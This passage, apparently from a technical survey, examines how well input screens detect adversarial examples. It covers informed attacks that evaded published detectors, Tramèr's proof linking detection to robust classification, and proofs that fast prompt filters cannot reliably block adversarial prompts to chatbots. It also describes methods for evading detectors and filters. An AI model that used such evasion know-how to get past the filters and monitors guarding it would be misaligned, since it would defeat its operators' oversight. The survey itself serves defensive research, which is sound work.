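| Separate network that reads pixels | MNIST: catches 98%. CIFAR-10: 70% with 40% false alarms | MNIST: always succeeds, with about 10% more distortion |
| Separate network that reads activations | CIFAR-10: catches 81% with 28% false alarms | CIFAR-10: succeeds with 34% more distortion |
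| Variation in the least important principal components | MNIST: works. CIFAR-10: finds no difference | MNIST: succeeds by leaving those components alone |
| Classifier that uses only the main principal components | No separate result | MNIST: easier to attack than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of the activations | MNIST: catches 62% with 37% false alarms. CIFAR-10: 56% with 40% | No separate attack needed |
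| MMD test on batches | Misses batches of 100 on MNIST and 10,000 on CIFAR-10 | No separate attack needed |
| Density of the activations | MNIST: works. CIFAR-10: fails | MNIST: succeeds with 86% more distortion |
| Randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout) | MNIST: catches 75%. CIFAR-10: 95% | Succeeds 98% of the time, with 80% more distortion on MNIST and about five times as much on CIFAR-10 |
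| Blurring the image | MNIST: undoes 80% of low-confidence attacks | Succeeds with no more distortion |

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had believed, even against an uninformed attacker, partly because the inventors had often tested them on weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, the network that takes activations as input caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images but only 81% of Carlini-Wagner images, with many false alarms.

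Carlini and Wagner could evade all ten detectors they tested when they had full knowledge of the detector. On CIFAR-10, the altered images still looked the same as the originals to a person. They concluded that detectors working directly on pixel values were too simple to succeed, which counts against data feature analysis. However, none of the ten used Fourier magnitudes, natural scene statistics or noise residuals, so the study is only indirect evidence about detectors that do.

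The dropout detector also shows how easily a weak attack can make a defence look more robust than it is. The detector still caught 60% of the images from the researchers' first redesigned attack. They found that the attack's loss function was poorly suited to the search, and after they replaced it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Later re-evaluations had similar results. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes two of them. Athalye and colleagues circumvented seven of nine defences accepted in 2018 by ICLR, a leading conference. Those seven had relied on making gradients hard to follow rather than on real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues then broke all thirteen defences they examined from 2018 to 2020. Both teams chose which defences to examine, and many of those were not input screens, but together the results make an untested claim of robustness hard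 to accept.

Recent detectors can also fail completely. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-10 images with unusually large perturbations. The detector caught all of these images at a false alarm rate of 5%. When the attacker added a small penalty for distance from the clean activations, the detection rate fell to 0%, while the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

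A detector can do better if its designers train it on attacks against itself. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, on images altered to fool both it and the classifier. The screen flags an input if the verifier assigns a low probability to the classifier's answer. They then attacked the finished system with full knowledge of it. With PGD and an L∞ limit of 8/255, 57.2% of the images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier on CIFAR-10, 56.9% on SVHN, and 51.3% on STL-10, a set of larger photographs.

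With a Carlini-Wagner attack and an L2 limit of 3.0, however, 95.6% of attacks got past the verifier on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. Changing every number in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but 5.2 for an STL-10 photograph at its full size of 96 by 96 pixels. A limit of 3.0 therefore allows larger attacks than the verifier was trained on for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but smaller ones for full-size STL-10 images.

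Patch defences have had mixed results. Zheng and colleagues report that attackers who knew the defence easily bypassed SAC, which uses a trained network to outline patches, while PAD held up well. They argue that removing the traits PAD looks for also makes a patch less effective. But attackers do not always need to know the defence. Adversarial clothes have defeated seven defences they were not designed to beat.

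### Why one more measurement may not help

An attack on an unprotected model must make the model give the wrong answer while keeping the perturbation within its limit. If the attacker knows which screen is in use, she must also keep its measurement below the threshold. She can often do all three because an image has so many pixel values to adjust.

The toy classifier from the first section has 1,000 inputs, and an attacker who changes each by 0.1 moves the total by 1.0, from +0.5 to −0.5. Suppose the defender adds a screen that raises an alarm if any of 400 particular inputs changes at all. The attacker can avoid the alarm by changing only the other 600. This moves the total by 0.6, to −0.1, so the classifier still gives the wrong answer, even though the screen detects every change to the 400 inputs it covers.

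If the screen checked 600 inputs, the attacker could move the total by only 0.4, and the attack would fail. A measurement therefore helps if it covers enough of the inputs that affect the model's output. But a screen this strict would also flag most clean images, since their pixels vary too. Real screens allow a range of normal values, and the attacker can use all of that range.

An attack may succeed even under a constraint that seems severe. Carlini and Wagner changed only the main principal components of MNIST images and still fooled the classifier. When a screen combines many measurements, the only way to find out how much an attacker can change without being detected is to attack it.

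### Secrecy, randomness and cost

Defenders can respond to this argument by keeping the screen secret, randomizing it, or accepting that attackers will sometimes evade it as long as doing so takes a lot of effort.

Keeping a screen's details secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can build her own version. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training data in half, gave one half to the attacker and trained the defended model on the other. Attacks developed on the attacker's copy of the retrained classifier fooled the real one 98% of the time, with only 4% more distortion than the same kind of attack on an unprotected model. The attacker needed only 5% of the training data to evade the detector based on activation density. She had to know what type of detector was in place, so these results do not cover a screen whose existence is secret.

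A more elaborate approach builds a secret key into the measurement. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) scale each pixel up to a whole number, then round it down or up to the next prime, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. For example, a pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is either 0.37 or 0.41. The detector then compares how the image relates to its neighbours in this rounded version with how it relates to them in the network's activations. They report strong results, including against adaptive attackers, and under certain assumptions they prove bounds on how clean and attacked images behave.

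The secret may add little protection, though. In the paper's example with four decimal places, neighbouring primes are at most 0.0036 apart, slightly less than one brightness level in an 8-bit image. An attacker who guessed every bit wrongly would still know each rounded pixel to within one brightness level. Whether that is close enough for an attack to succeed depends on how sensitive the comparison is, and finding out would require testing an attack that guesses the bits.

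Google tests its defences for Gemini with attacks designed around each one, rather than relying on secrecy. Tests without such attacks can miss what a resourceful attacker would do, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*.

The evidence for randomness is better. In Carlini and Wagner's study, dropout was the most effective of the ten defences and the only one they considered not completely broken. Dropout switches off parts of the network at random, so an attacker has to find a larger perturbation that works for nearly all combinations, although on CIFAR-10 it was still too small to see.

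When a defence adds independent noise to each result, attackers usually average many results. Averaging 100 reduces the noise to a tenth. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) explains that averaging removes random variation but not a consistent shift in one direction. It describes a defence that uses such a shift to mislead attackers who send many queries, and that held up against averaging. The defence changes the model's outputs rather than screening its inputs, but the principle could apply to an input screen. Zheng and colleagues suggest that DIFFender, a patch defence, resisted informed attackers better than a similar defence because it uses a diffusion model, whose random steps make the attack harder to optimise.

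The evidence that screens make attacks harder is fairly consistent, but the effect is often small. In the ten-detector study, attackers needed anywhere from the same amount of distortion to about five times as much. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that looks for suspicious series of queries, and reports that an adaptive attack called OARS beat it only by adding a lot of noise. The paper argues that this defeats the purpose of an adversarial attack. That is true if a person will look at the image, but the attacker may not mind the noise if nobody will, as with many automated uploads.

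### Perturbations made of real patterns

The evasions described so far hide an abnormal perturbation from the screen. In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many perturbations are not abnormal. A model learns patterns that predict the label, including faint ones that people do not notice, and an attacker can add or remove those patterns.

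Here a "feature" is a pattern in the data that helps to predict the label, which is narrower than the measurements a screen makes. For a feature φ that gives each label a score,

usefulness = E[φᵧ(x)],

robust usefulness = E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φᵧ(x + δ)],

where φᵧ is the score for the correct label y, δ is the perturbation and E is the average over the data. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but not after the worst allowed perturbation.

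Suppose photographs of frogs contain a faint stripe pattern with a strength of +0.01, and photographs of cats contain the same pattern at −0.01. A model can tell frogs from cats by the stripes alone. If an attacker adds 0.02 to a cat photograph, its stripe strength becomes +0.01, which is normal for a frog, so a screen that measures stripes doesn't flag it. If the attacker adds 0.06, the strength rises to +0.05, which no real frog has, so the screen can detect the attack even though it uses a real pattern. The combination of a cat's shape and a frog's stripes may also be unusual, but a screen can detect this only if it can recognise the cat.

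The main evidence comes from training on adversarial images, an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They altered each training image so that a model gave it a randomly chosen label, then used that wrong label as the correct one, so that cats were labelled as ships and frogs as trucks. A new model trained only on these images labelled 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned something from the perturbations that also worked on clean photographs.

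In a harder version, every image was labelled as the next class in the list. A model that learned from the visible objects would label nearly every test image as the next class and score close to 0%. The new model scored 33.4%, so the patterns in the perturbations outweighed the visible objects for about a third of the test images.

Some attacks do not use such patterns. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs", blind spots of one particular trained model. To tell the two apart, they train four more copies of the model from different random starting points. Copies tend to learn the same useful patterns but not the same accidental blind spots. If the copies also change their answer, the attack probably used a real pattern. The measure is

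JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ.

Here f̃ is the average of the four copies' probabilities, x is the clean image and x′ the attacked one. JS is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which measures how different two lists of probabilities are, and ρ is its typical value for two clean images, one with each of the two labels involved. A result near 1 means the copies' average probabilities differ as much between the original and attacked images as they typically do between, say, a real frog and a real cat. A result near 0 means the attack barely changes them.

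The table gives each model's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, and the share of successful attacks with a JS_Δ below 0.10, which are the clearest bugs:

| L∞ limit | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: bugs | Adversarially trained model: accuracy | Adversarially trained model: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
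| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The smallest attacks on the ordinary model mostly exploit bugs. At 8/255, a common limit in tests of screens, nearly all attacks change patterns that the other copies of the model also rely on.

The cut-off of 0.10 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues say that the two kinds of attack probably lie on a continuous scale. Copies with the same design could also share a weakness unrelated to real patterns. To check this, the researchers repeated the training experiment with perturbations chosen not to fool the other copies. The new models scored 11.3% and 7.8% on clean images, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% before. The models learned almost nothing about real photographs from these perturbations, which supports the researchers' interpretation.

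Altering the image also affects the two kinds of attack differently. Crawford and colleagues applied the same random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Ordinary PGD images with a limit of 16/255 kept the wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images made to exploit bugs returned to the correct label 85.7% of the time.

This may help explain feature squeezing's results in the eight-detector comparison. Squeezing caught 73.6% of PGD images with a small L2 limit but only 0.2% of those with an L∞ limit of 16. If small perturbations often exploit bugs, squeezing can undo them, while larger ones that use real patterns survive. The detector based on natural scene statistics caught a greater share of the large perturbations than of the small ones, because a large perturbation disturbs the pixels whether or not its pattern is real. Squeezing differs from cropping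 and rotation, so the link is plausible but untested.

A different training method can remove most of the bugs without making the real patterns harder to alter. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a model so that small changes to its weights do not raise the loss much. On CIFAR-10, it cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, while the average L∞ change needed to alter the real patterns stayed at 0.013, about 3 on the 0 to 255 scale. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051, or about 13. A perturbation of that size gives a screen more to measure, but the shift towards low frequencies described earlier makes the perturbation harder to find.

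## Why a screen is a first layer and not a complete defence

A screen that an informed attacker can evade may still be worth installing. It stops some attackers who don't know about it. It also leaves the model unchanged, can protect several models at once, and records suspicious inputs. It can be inexpensive, and its owner can change it quickly. How much these benefits matter depends on the screen and on the people who use the service.

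### The case for screening first

A frequency threshold or a perplexity filter needs far less computation than the model it protects. Screens that rerun the model, such as feature squeezing, multiply the computation needed for every answer.

An operator can save computing by checking inputs in stages. *AMDS* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) does this for a network intrusion detection system. Six classifiers examine each sample, and if their predictions agree with high confidence, the system accepts the result at once. The rest go to slower checks. Suppose a quick check uses 1 unit of computing, a thorough one uses 100, and the quick check forwards 5% of inputs. The average is then 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6 units per input, compared with 100 if every input got the thorough check.

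Running the thorough check only on inputs that the quick check forwards saves work but lets more attacks through, because attacks the quick check misses never reach the thorough one. If the quick check forwards 90% of attacks and the thorough check catches 90% of those, the system catches 81%.

A screen leaves the model unchanged, which matters most to an operator who rents the model or has already certified it. The screen may still need training, as FeatureLens and Jedi do, and the operator has to recheck its threshold when the inputs or the model change.

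A screen that uses only the input can be used with several models, but an attacker who learns to evade it can do so for all of them. It may also protect some models less well than others, as frequency screens do with adversarially trained models.

The record is an advantage over adversarial training, which gives no sign that anyone has attacked the model. A cluster of high scores from one account may reveal an attacker who is still searching for an input that works. But a log of alarms leaves out the attacks that the screen missed, and most of its entries will be false alarms if attacks are rare. If the operator also stored the scores of accepted inputs, she could search for earlier cases after discovering a new attack, but she would have to keep data about all her users.

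Changing a screen's threshold takes minutes, while adversarial training requires retraining the model with many times the usual computation. But a new threshold helps against a new attack only if the attack scores higher than clean inputs on something the screen already measures. Otherwise the defender needs a new measurement, and probably examples of the attack to choose it. Attackers can start testing the updated screen as soon as it is running.

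### What false alarms cost

Even with a false alarm rate of 1%, regular users are likely to have a request wrongly rejected eventually, because they send many. If each request has an independent 1% chance of rejection, someone who sends 20 a day has an 18% chance of at least one rejection on any given day and a 99.8% chance over 30 days.

In practice, the rejections will not be spread evenly across users. The same 1% could mean that 98% of users never notice the screen, while the other 2%, such as people who write in a language the measuring model handles poorly, have half their requests rejected.

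Sending flagged inputs to a person instead of rejecting them is kinder to users but takes more staff time. A service that flags 5% of 100,000 images a day has 5,000 to review. At one minute each, that is about 83 hours of work a day. A slower automatic check would cost less than human review and could clear many of the false alarms.

Rejections can also help an attacker. She learns from each one that she altered the input too much, and she can use this to search for an alteration that passes. An operator who flags inputs silently reveals less. In some systems, an attacker may even want the rejection. If a car's screen rejects every image of a stop sign with a noisy sticker on it, the attacker has stopped the car from reading the sign without fooling the classifier.

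### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting adversarial images is not much easier than making a model label them correctly, at least if computing time is unlimited. His proof shows how to turn any robust detector into a robust classifier. Many researchers had taken up detection because it looked like the easier problem.

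The proof treats the classifier and the screen as one system, which either gives an input a label or rejects it. This system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- It accepts x and labels it correctly.
- It either rejects or correctly labels every altered version of x within distance ε.

The new classifier is not allowed to reject anything. When it receives an input x̂, it follows these steps:

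1. Run the detector on x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts. Call it x′ and return its label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find an accepted input, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of x̂. The search may find a different input x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂ and therefore within ε of x, so its label must also be right.

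For example, imagine that every image is a point on a line. A clean cat is at 0, a clean dog is at 20, and the detector is robust at a distance of 8. It must therefore label each point from −8 to 8 "cat" or reject it, and each point from 12 to 28 "dog" or reject it. It may do anything with points between 8 and 12.

An attacker moves the cat to 4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8 and can find only the label "cat". If the attacker moves the cat to 7 instead, the classifier searches from 3 to 11. The detector might accept the point at 11 as a dog, so the classifier could return the wrong label. The classifier's guarantee therefore covers only half the detector's distance.

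Searching for an accepted input is the difficult part. A small CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so trying only three values for each would mean more than 10¹⁴⁶⁵ combinations. A gradient method might find an accepted input much faster, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists. Tramèr therefore presents the classifier as a way to check claims about detectors rather than something to deploy.

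The conversion also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, the defender can build a detector for distance ε that rejects any input with a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. Suppose the classifier mislabels an attacked image within ε of a clean image x. The point halfway between the two images is within ε/2 of both, so the classifier labels it correctly, and the detector rejects the attacked image because their labels differ. This detector also needs an infeasible search, and it rejects every clean image on which the classifier is not robust.

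### What published detection rates imply

Suppose a paper reports a detector that is robust on 90% of CIFAR-10 images with an L∞ limit of 8/255. If that result is correct, Tramèr's proof implies that some classifier labels at least 90% of images correctly under attack with a limit of 4/255. When he wrote, the best known classifier reached about 79%. The detector would therefore imply a large advance in classification that its inventors had not claimed.

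Tramèr argues that the implied classifier is a relevant comparison for ordinary classifiers even though it is impossibly slow, because computing power does not seem to be what limits robust classifiers. Adversarial training can already reach 100% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10's training images, but this does not carry over to new images. More data helps with that, but his construction uses no more data than the detector did. He acknowledges that this is evidence and not proof.

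He then examined 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he used the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 100% − false alarm rate − share of attacks missed − share of clean images mislabelled.

For example, one CIFAR-10 detector had a false alarm rate of 20% and missed 19% of attacks, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. From these figures, the bound gives an accuracy under attack of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 4, but the best classifier reached only 10% at half that distance.

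For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. They include several that appeared earlier:

| Detector | Images | ε | Accuracy under attack implied at ε/2 | Best known classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
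| Hendrycks and Gimpel's principal components | ImageNet | L∞, 10/255 | At least 76% | 30% |
| Detector by Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

The row for Hendrycks and Gimpel is a loose comparison because they used the smaller Tiny-ImageNet photographs. Roth and colleagues' detector is one of the two that had plausible results by this test.

The high detection rates come mostly from weak tests. Most of the papers measured how many images from a few fixed attacks the detector caught, and Tramèr treated those rates as estimates of the worst case. That is unfair to a paper that claims only to catch certain attacks by uninformed attackers, because the proof does not contradict that claim. The proof does mean that the same rate is no guarantee against informed attackers. Some of the papers had tried informed attacks, but probably not strong ones. One reported success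 on MNIST with an L2 limit of 8.9, which is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another.

Defences with a mathematical guarantee fit the theory closely. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% against perturbations of up to 4/255, and one detector had 37% against perturbations of up to 8/255. Being allowed to reject inputs therefore seems to double the perturbation size a defence can withstand. This gain is worthwhile, but a detector that withstands everything would need a far better classifier than anyone has.

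The proof does not cover patches. It needs a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε, and the usual measure of a patch's size, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not have this property. If x̂ differs from x by a patch in the left corner and x′ differs from x̂ by a patch in the right corner, then x and x′ differ in two places that no single patch covers. The definition of robustness also counts every rejected attack as a success, so a car that rejects every stop sign with a sticker on it would score well even though it identifies none of those signs.

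### When the defender may also correct the answer

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, compare detection with mitigation. In detection, the defender must flag an input whenever the model's answer to it is wrong. In mitigation, the defender must either flag the input or give a correct answer of their own. The paper assumes that whoever trained the model was honest, everyone has a realistic amount of computing power, and the defender must let ordinary inputs through. The attacker may send any input, not only slightly altered ones.

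For classification, they prove that mitigation is possible exactly when detection is. A defender who can detect errors can mitigate them by returning the model's answer and flagging it when she detects an error. Conversely, if she can mitigate errors, she can detect them by comparing her answer with the model's and flagging the input if the two differ. Each input has only one correct label, so if her answer is right and the model's is different, the model's is wrong. Feature squeezing makes the same kind of comparison, but doesn't guarantee that the answer for the squeezed copy is right.

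Both conversions are efficient, unlike Tramèr's search. This is possible because Gluch and Goldwasser still let the mitigating defender reject inputs, whereas Tramèr's classifier has to label every input. Their result therefore does not make robust classification easier.

The comparison breaks down for models that write text, because two good summaries of an article can differ in almost every sentence. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that detection and mitigation really can come apart here. There is a task with many valid answers per input for which the following holds, for any number K of training examples:

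- Mitigation is possible if the trainer uses K examples, the defender uses about √K fresh ones, and the attacker uses far fewer than K.
- Detection is impossible if the trainer uses K examples, even if the detector may use many more than K and the attacker has only a small fixed number.

With a million training examples, √K is 1,000, so the mitigating defender needs much less data than the trainer, although the exact amount also depends on a constant factor.

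The theorem assumes that three cryptographic tools exist: encryption that allows computing on encrypted data (identity-based fully homomorphic encryption), short proofs that anyone can check and that reveal only that a statement is true (publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs), and digital signatures that nobody can forge, even for a message that already has one. The researchers designed the task for the proof, so the theorem does not show that real chatbots face such tasks. But it does refute the assumption that a defender must recognise an attack to answer it safely.

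Mitigation has not been easy in practice either. According to a later version of Gluch and Goldwasser's paper, Croce and colleagues tested defences, such as purification, that do extra computing on each input. Against informed attackers, none did better than an unchanging model, despite the extra computing. The same version cites more encouraging results for language models that reason before they answer. Giving these models more time to reason made them more resistant to many kinds of attack, with some exceptions, such as when the attacker could make the model reason less.

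### Filters that are faster than the model

A chatbot's prompt filter is usually much smaller than the chatbot, which is why it is cheap. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference. Their main theorem starts from any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough. It states that there is a language model, and a source of adversarial prompts that is about as quick to run as the harmless one, with these properties:

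- The adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful answers.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computing time to open. The model has enough time to open it, but the filter does not.

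This means that no fast measurement of the text, including perplexity, can distinguish the two groups of prompts. If one could, a filter could use it to separate them.

Ball and colleagues prove four further results, each with its own assumptions:

| What the filter does | Special conditions | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts or rejects prompts | The attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse | All that run in a realistic time |
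| Accepts or rejects prompts | The model has a public key, which the filter also knows | Public-key encryption | All that run in a realistic time |
| Accepts or rejects answers | Neither the model nor the filter can directly look up how harmful an answer is | Time-lock puzzles | All efficient filters, even some that run for longer than the model |
| Rewrites prompts | A watermark (a hidden mark in generated text) would survive the filter's edits | A secure watermark of this kind | Efficient filters limited to those edits |

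The result about answers concerns harm that is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. A filter can easily catch a bomb recipe, but detecting the harm in this plan might require analysing its consequences.

These theorems show that troublesome models exist, but not that any model in use is one of them. The researchers concede that the model in their main theorem may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. They cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that once looked purely theoretical, but that thieves used to steal more than 60 million dollars in 2016. Their conclusion that filters outside a model cannot make it safe goes further than the proofs, which show only that no type of fast filter can be guaranteed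 to work for every model. A particular filter may still work well for a particular model.

A milder version of the difference in ability that they describe does occur in practice. A chatbot may be able to read a forbidden word drawn in keyboard characters that a small text filter cannot. A larger filter would narrow the gap, but it would cost more, and Ball and colleagues point out that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself is safe. Anthropic's probe probably reduces the problem in another way, because it uses Claude's own activations.

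### Whether the layers fail together

The model behind a screen may resist some of the attacks that the screen misses. Suppose a screen misses 20% of attacks, and 40% of the same attacks would fool the model if it had no screen. Out of 1,000 attacks, the screen misses 200. If the failures are independent, 40% of those 200 fool the model, so 80 attacks succeed, or 8% of the total.

But the two may fail on the same attacks. If all 200 missed attacks also fool the model, 20% succeed. At the other extreme, all 400 attacks that fool the model could be among the 800 that the screen catches, and then none succeed. The general formula is

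share that succeed = share the screen misses × share of the missed attacks that fool the model.

The last number, the model's failure rate on attacks that the screen misses, should be measured. Multiplying two published failure rates assumes that this number equals the model's overall failure rate, which may be far from true. Once the attacker knows about the screen, the combined failure rate can exceed even 20%, because she can design attacks that get past both layers, and the earlier failure rates don't apply to those attacks.

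Adding layers also adds false alarms. Two screens that each flag 5% of clean inputs together flag 9.75% if their errors are independent, and 10% if the errors never overlap. To keep the total at about 5%, the defender would have to set both screens to flag fewer inputs, and each would then miss more attacks.

Using two screens may be worthwhile if they have different weaknesses. In Aldahdooh and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing did best on small PGD perturbations and pixel statistics did best on large ones. Flagging every image that either screen flags would catch at least 73.6% of the PGD images with a small L2 limit and at least 93.2% of those with an L∞ limit of 16, with a false alarm rate of at most 11.7%. However, the attackers did not know about the screens, so these figures do not show how well the pair would work against someone trying to evade both.

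### Combined defences against informed attackers

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several weak defences combine into a strong one against an attacker who knows everything about the model and the defence. They started with feature squeezing because its filters are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. The table gives the average L2 distortion the attacker needed, on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on every image in all of these tests.

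| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Fewer colour levels (1 bit on MNIST, 3 bits on CIFAR-10) | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Median filter, 2 × 2 pixels | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| Detector that uses both filters | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On MNIST, the attacker needed 23% more distortion against the combination than against its stronger part. On CIFAR-10, the combination was apparently easier to beat than colour reduction alone. This is hard to believe, because an attacked image that gets past the combined detector will almost always fool the classifier after colour reduction too. The search against colour reduction alone must have missed smaller perturbations, so the figure of 0.945 overstates how much protection that filter gives.

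The MNIST result also depends on the detector's threshold. He and colleagues set it at 0.3076, about a hundred times the threshold that Xu and colleagues later used. With the stricter threshold, the same kind of attack still evaded the detector for most images, but no longer for all.

The second combination joined one classifier for all ten digits with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the digits. An input on which they disagreed would look suspicious. He and colleagues made all the relevant classifiers agree on a randomly chosen wrong digit, again for every image. This took 81% more distortion than fooling a single classifier.

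The third combination flagged an input if any of three CIFAR-10 detectors flagged it: Gong and colleagues' network, which takes pixels as input; Metzen and colleagues' networks, which take activations as input; or Feinman and colleagues' measure of how dense the activations are. Evading all three increased the distortion from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still too small to see.

He and colleagues then designed attacks against one detector at a time and checked how often they also got past the other two:

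| Attack designed to evade | Gets past Gong's detector | Gets past Metzen's detector | Gets past Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector added almost nothing against attacks designed to evade the other two, but those two caught about 80% of the attacks designed to evade Feinman's. An attacker would naturally start with the detector that is harder to evade.

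These experiments used at most 100 images per dataset, and all the defences date from 2017. *ATHENA* (2020) accepts that two or three transformations will not work against every attacker, but argues that a large and varied set of weak defences can make up for each other's failures. The defender trains a separate classifier on each transformed version of the training data and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Having to train and run many models gives up much of what made a screen attractive.

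A small combination of defences can also hold up if its parts resist different attacks. Zhang, Chang and colleagues' wavelet screen did little alone against informed attackers, but adding it to an adversarially trained detector more than doubled the detector's average precision on one clothing pattern. The screen pushes attackers towards low-contrast patterns, which adversarial training resists better. The three detectors that He and colleagues combined did not complement each other in this way.

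Defenders can't easily guess which combinations of defences will work. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* proposes a quick way to predict this. In tests on 30 untried combinations, its method scored 86% in balanced accuracy, compared with 36% for a naive method. Balanced accuracy averages a method's accuracy on combinations that work and its accuracy on those that don't, so random guessing would score 50%.

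### Combined defences for network traffic

Two studies of intrusion detection report much better results than He and colleagues did, but they tested their defences against weaker attacks. Alkadi and colleagues present their combination of feature squeezing and adversarial training as "defence in depth", the security principle of putting several barriers in an attacker's way. They tested six classifiers on three sets of network traffic, using only black-box attacks because an outsider is unlikely to get hold of the training data or the model's settings. That is sensible for a well-guarded system, but their best result, 100% accuracy, does not show how well the defences would work against an attacker who knows them.

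Olukola and Rahimi did test their system against attackers who knew its whole design. The system combines three signals, which it weights according to the likely type of attack: the uncertainty of the six classifiers' predictions, the disagreement among those predictions, and the traffic's Mahalanobis distance from normal traffic. Its accuracy under these attacks was 94.4%, and 4.2% of the attacks succeeded. Olukola and Rahimi caution that they tried only two such attacks and that the result is not a formal guarantee.

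They also report that no signal worked well alone, with AUCs between 13.8% and 54.9%, while the weighted combination reached 97.1%. This is weaker evidence for combining signals than it seems, because an AUC of 13.8% means that attacks usually score lower than clean traffic. A defender who flagged low scores instead of high ones would get an AUC of 86.2% from that signal alone.

The quick first stage accepts a sample if the classifiers' confidence is above 0.85 and their disagreement is below 0.15. But the disagreement among six classifiers choosing between seven types of traffic can never reach 0.15 under the published formula. Even if each classifier were certain of a different type, the result would be about 0.12, or 0.14 with another common definition of variance. The second condition, as described, therefore excludes nothing, and an attacker who makes the classifiers confident enough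 avoids all the later checks.

The comparison with adversarial training is not very demanding either. The system was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a group of adversarially trained classifiers, but that group was 0.6 points less accurate than one with ordinary training. Adversarial training usually helps a great deal against the attacks it covers, so this version may have been poor or unsuited to these data. Finally, Olukola and Rahimi set the detection threshold for a false alarm rate of 10%, which is high for a busy network where attacks are rare.

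### NIST's guidance

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy, is cautious about defences in general. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* reports that the agency sees significant challenges in mitigating attacks on machine-learning systems and has urged researchers to develop better methods. NIST's summary of the taxonomy also mentions the limitations of some existing mitigations. When it announced an earlier edition, NIST warned that developers have "no foolproof defense" against attackers who confuse or poison their systems.

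These warnings apply to both training-based defences and screens, so an operator who installs both still needs a plan for attacks that succeed. A bank, for example, could limit what the model can approve without human review.
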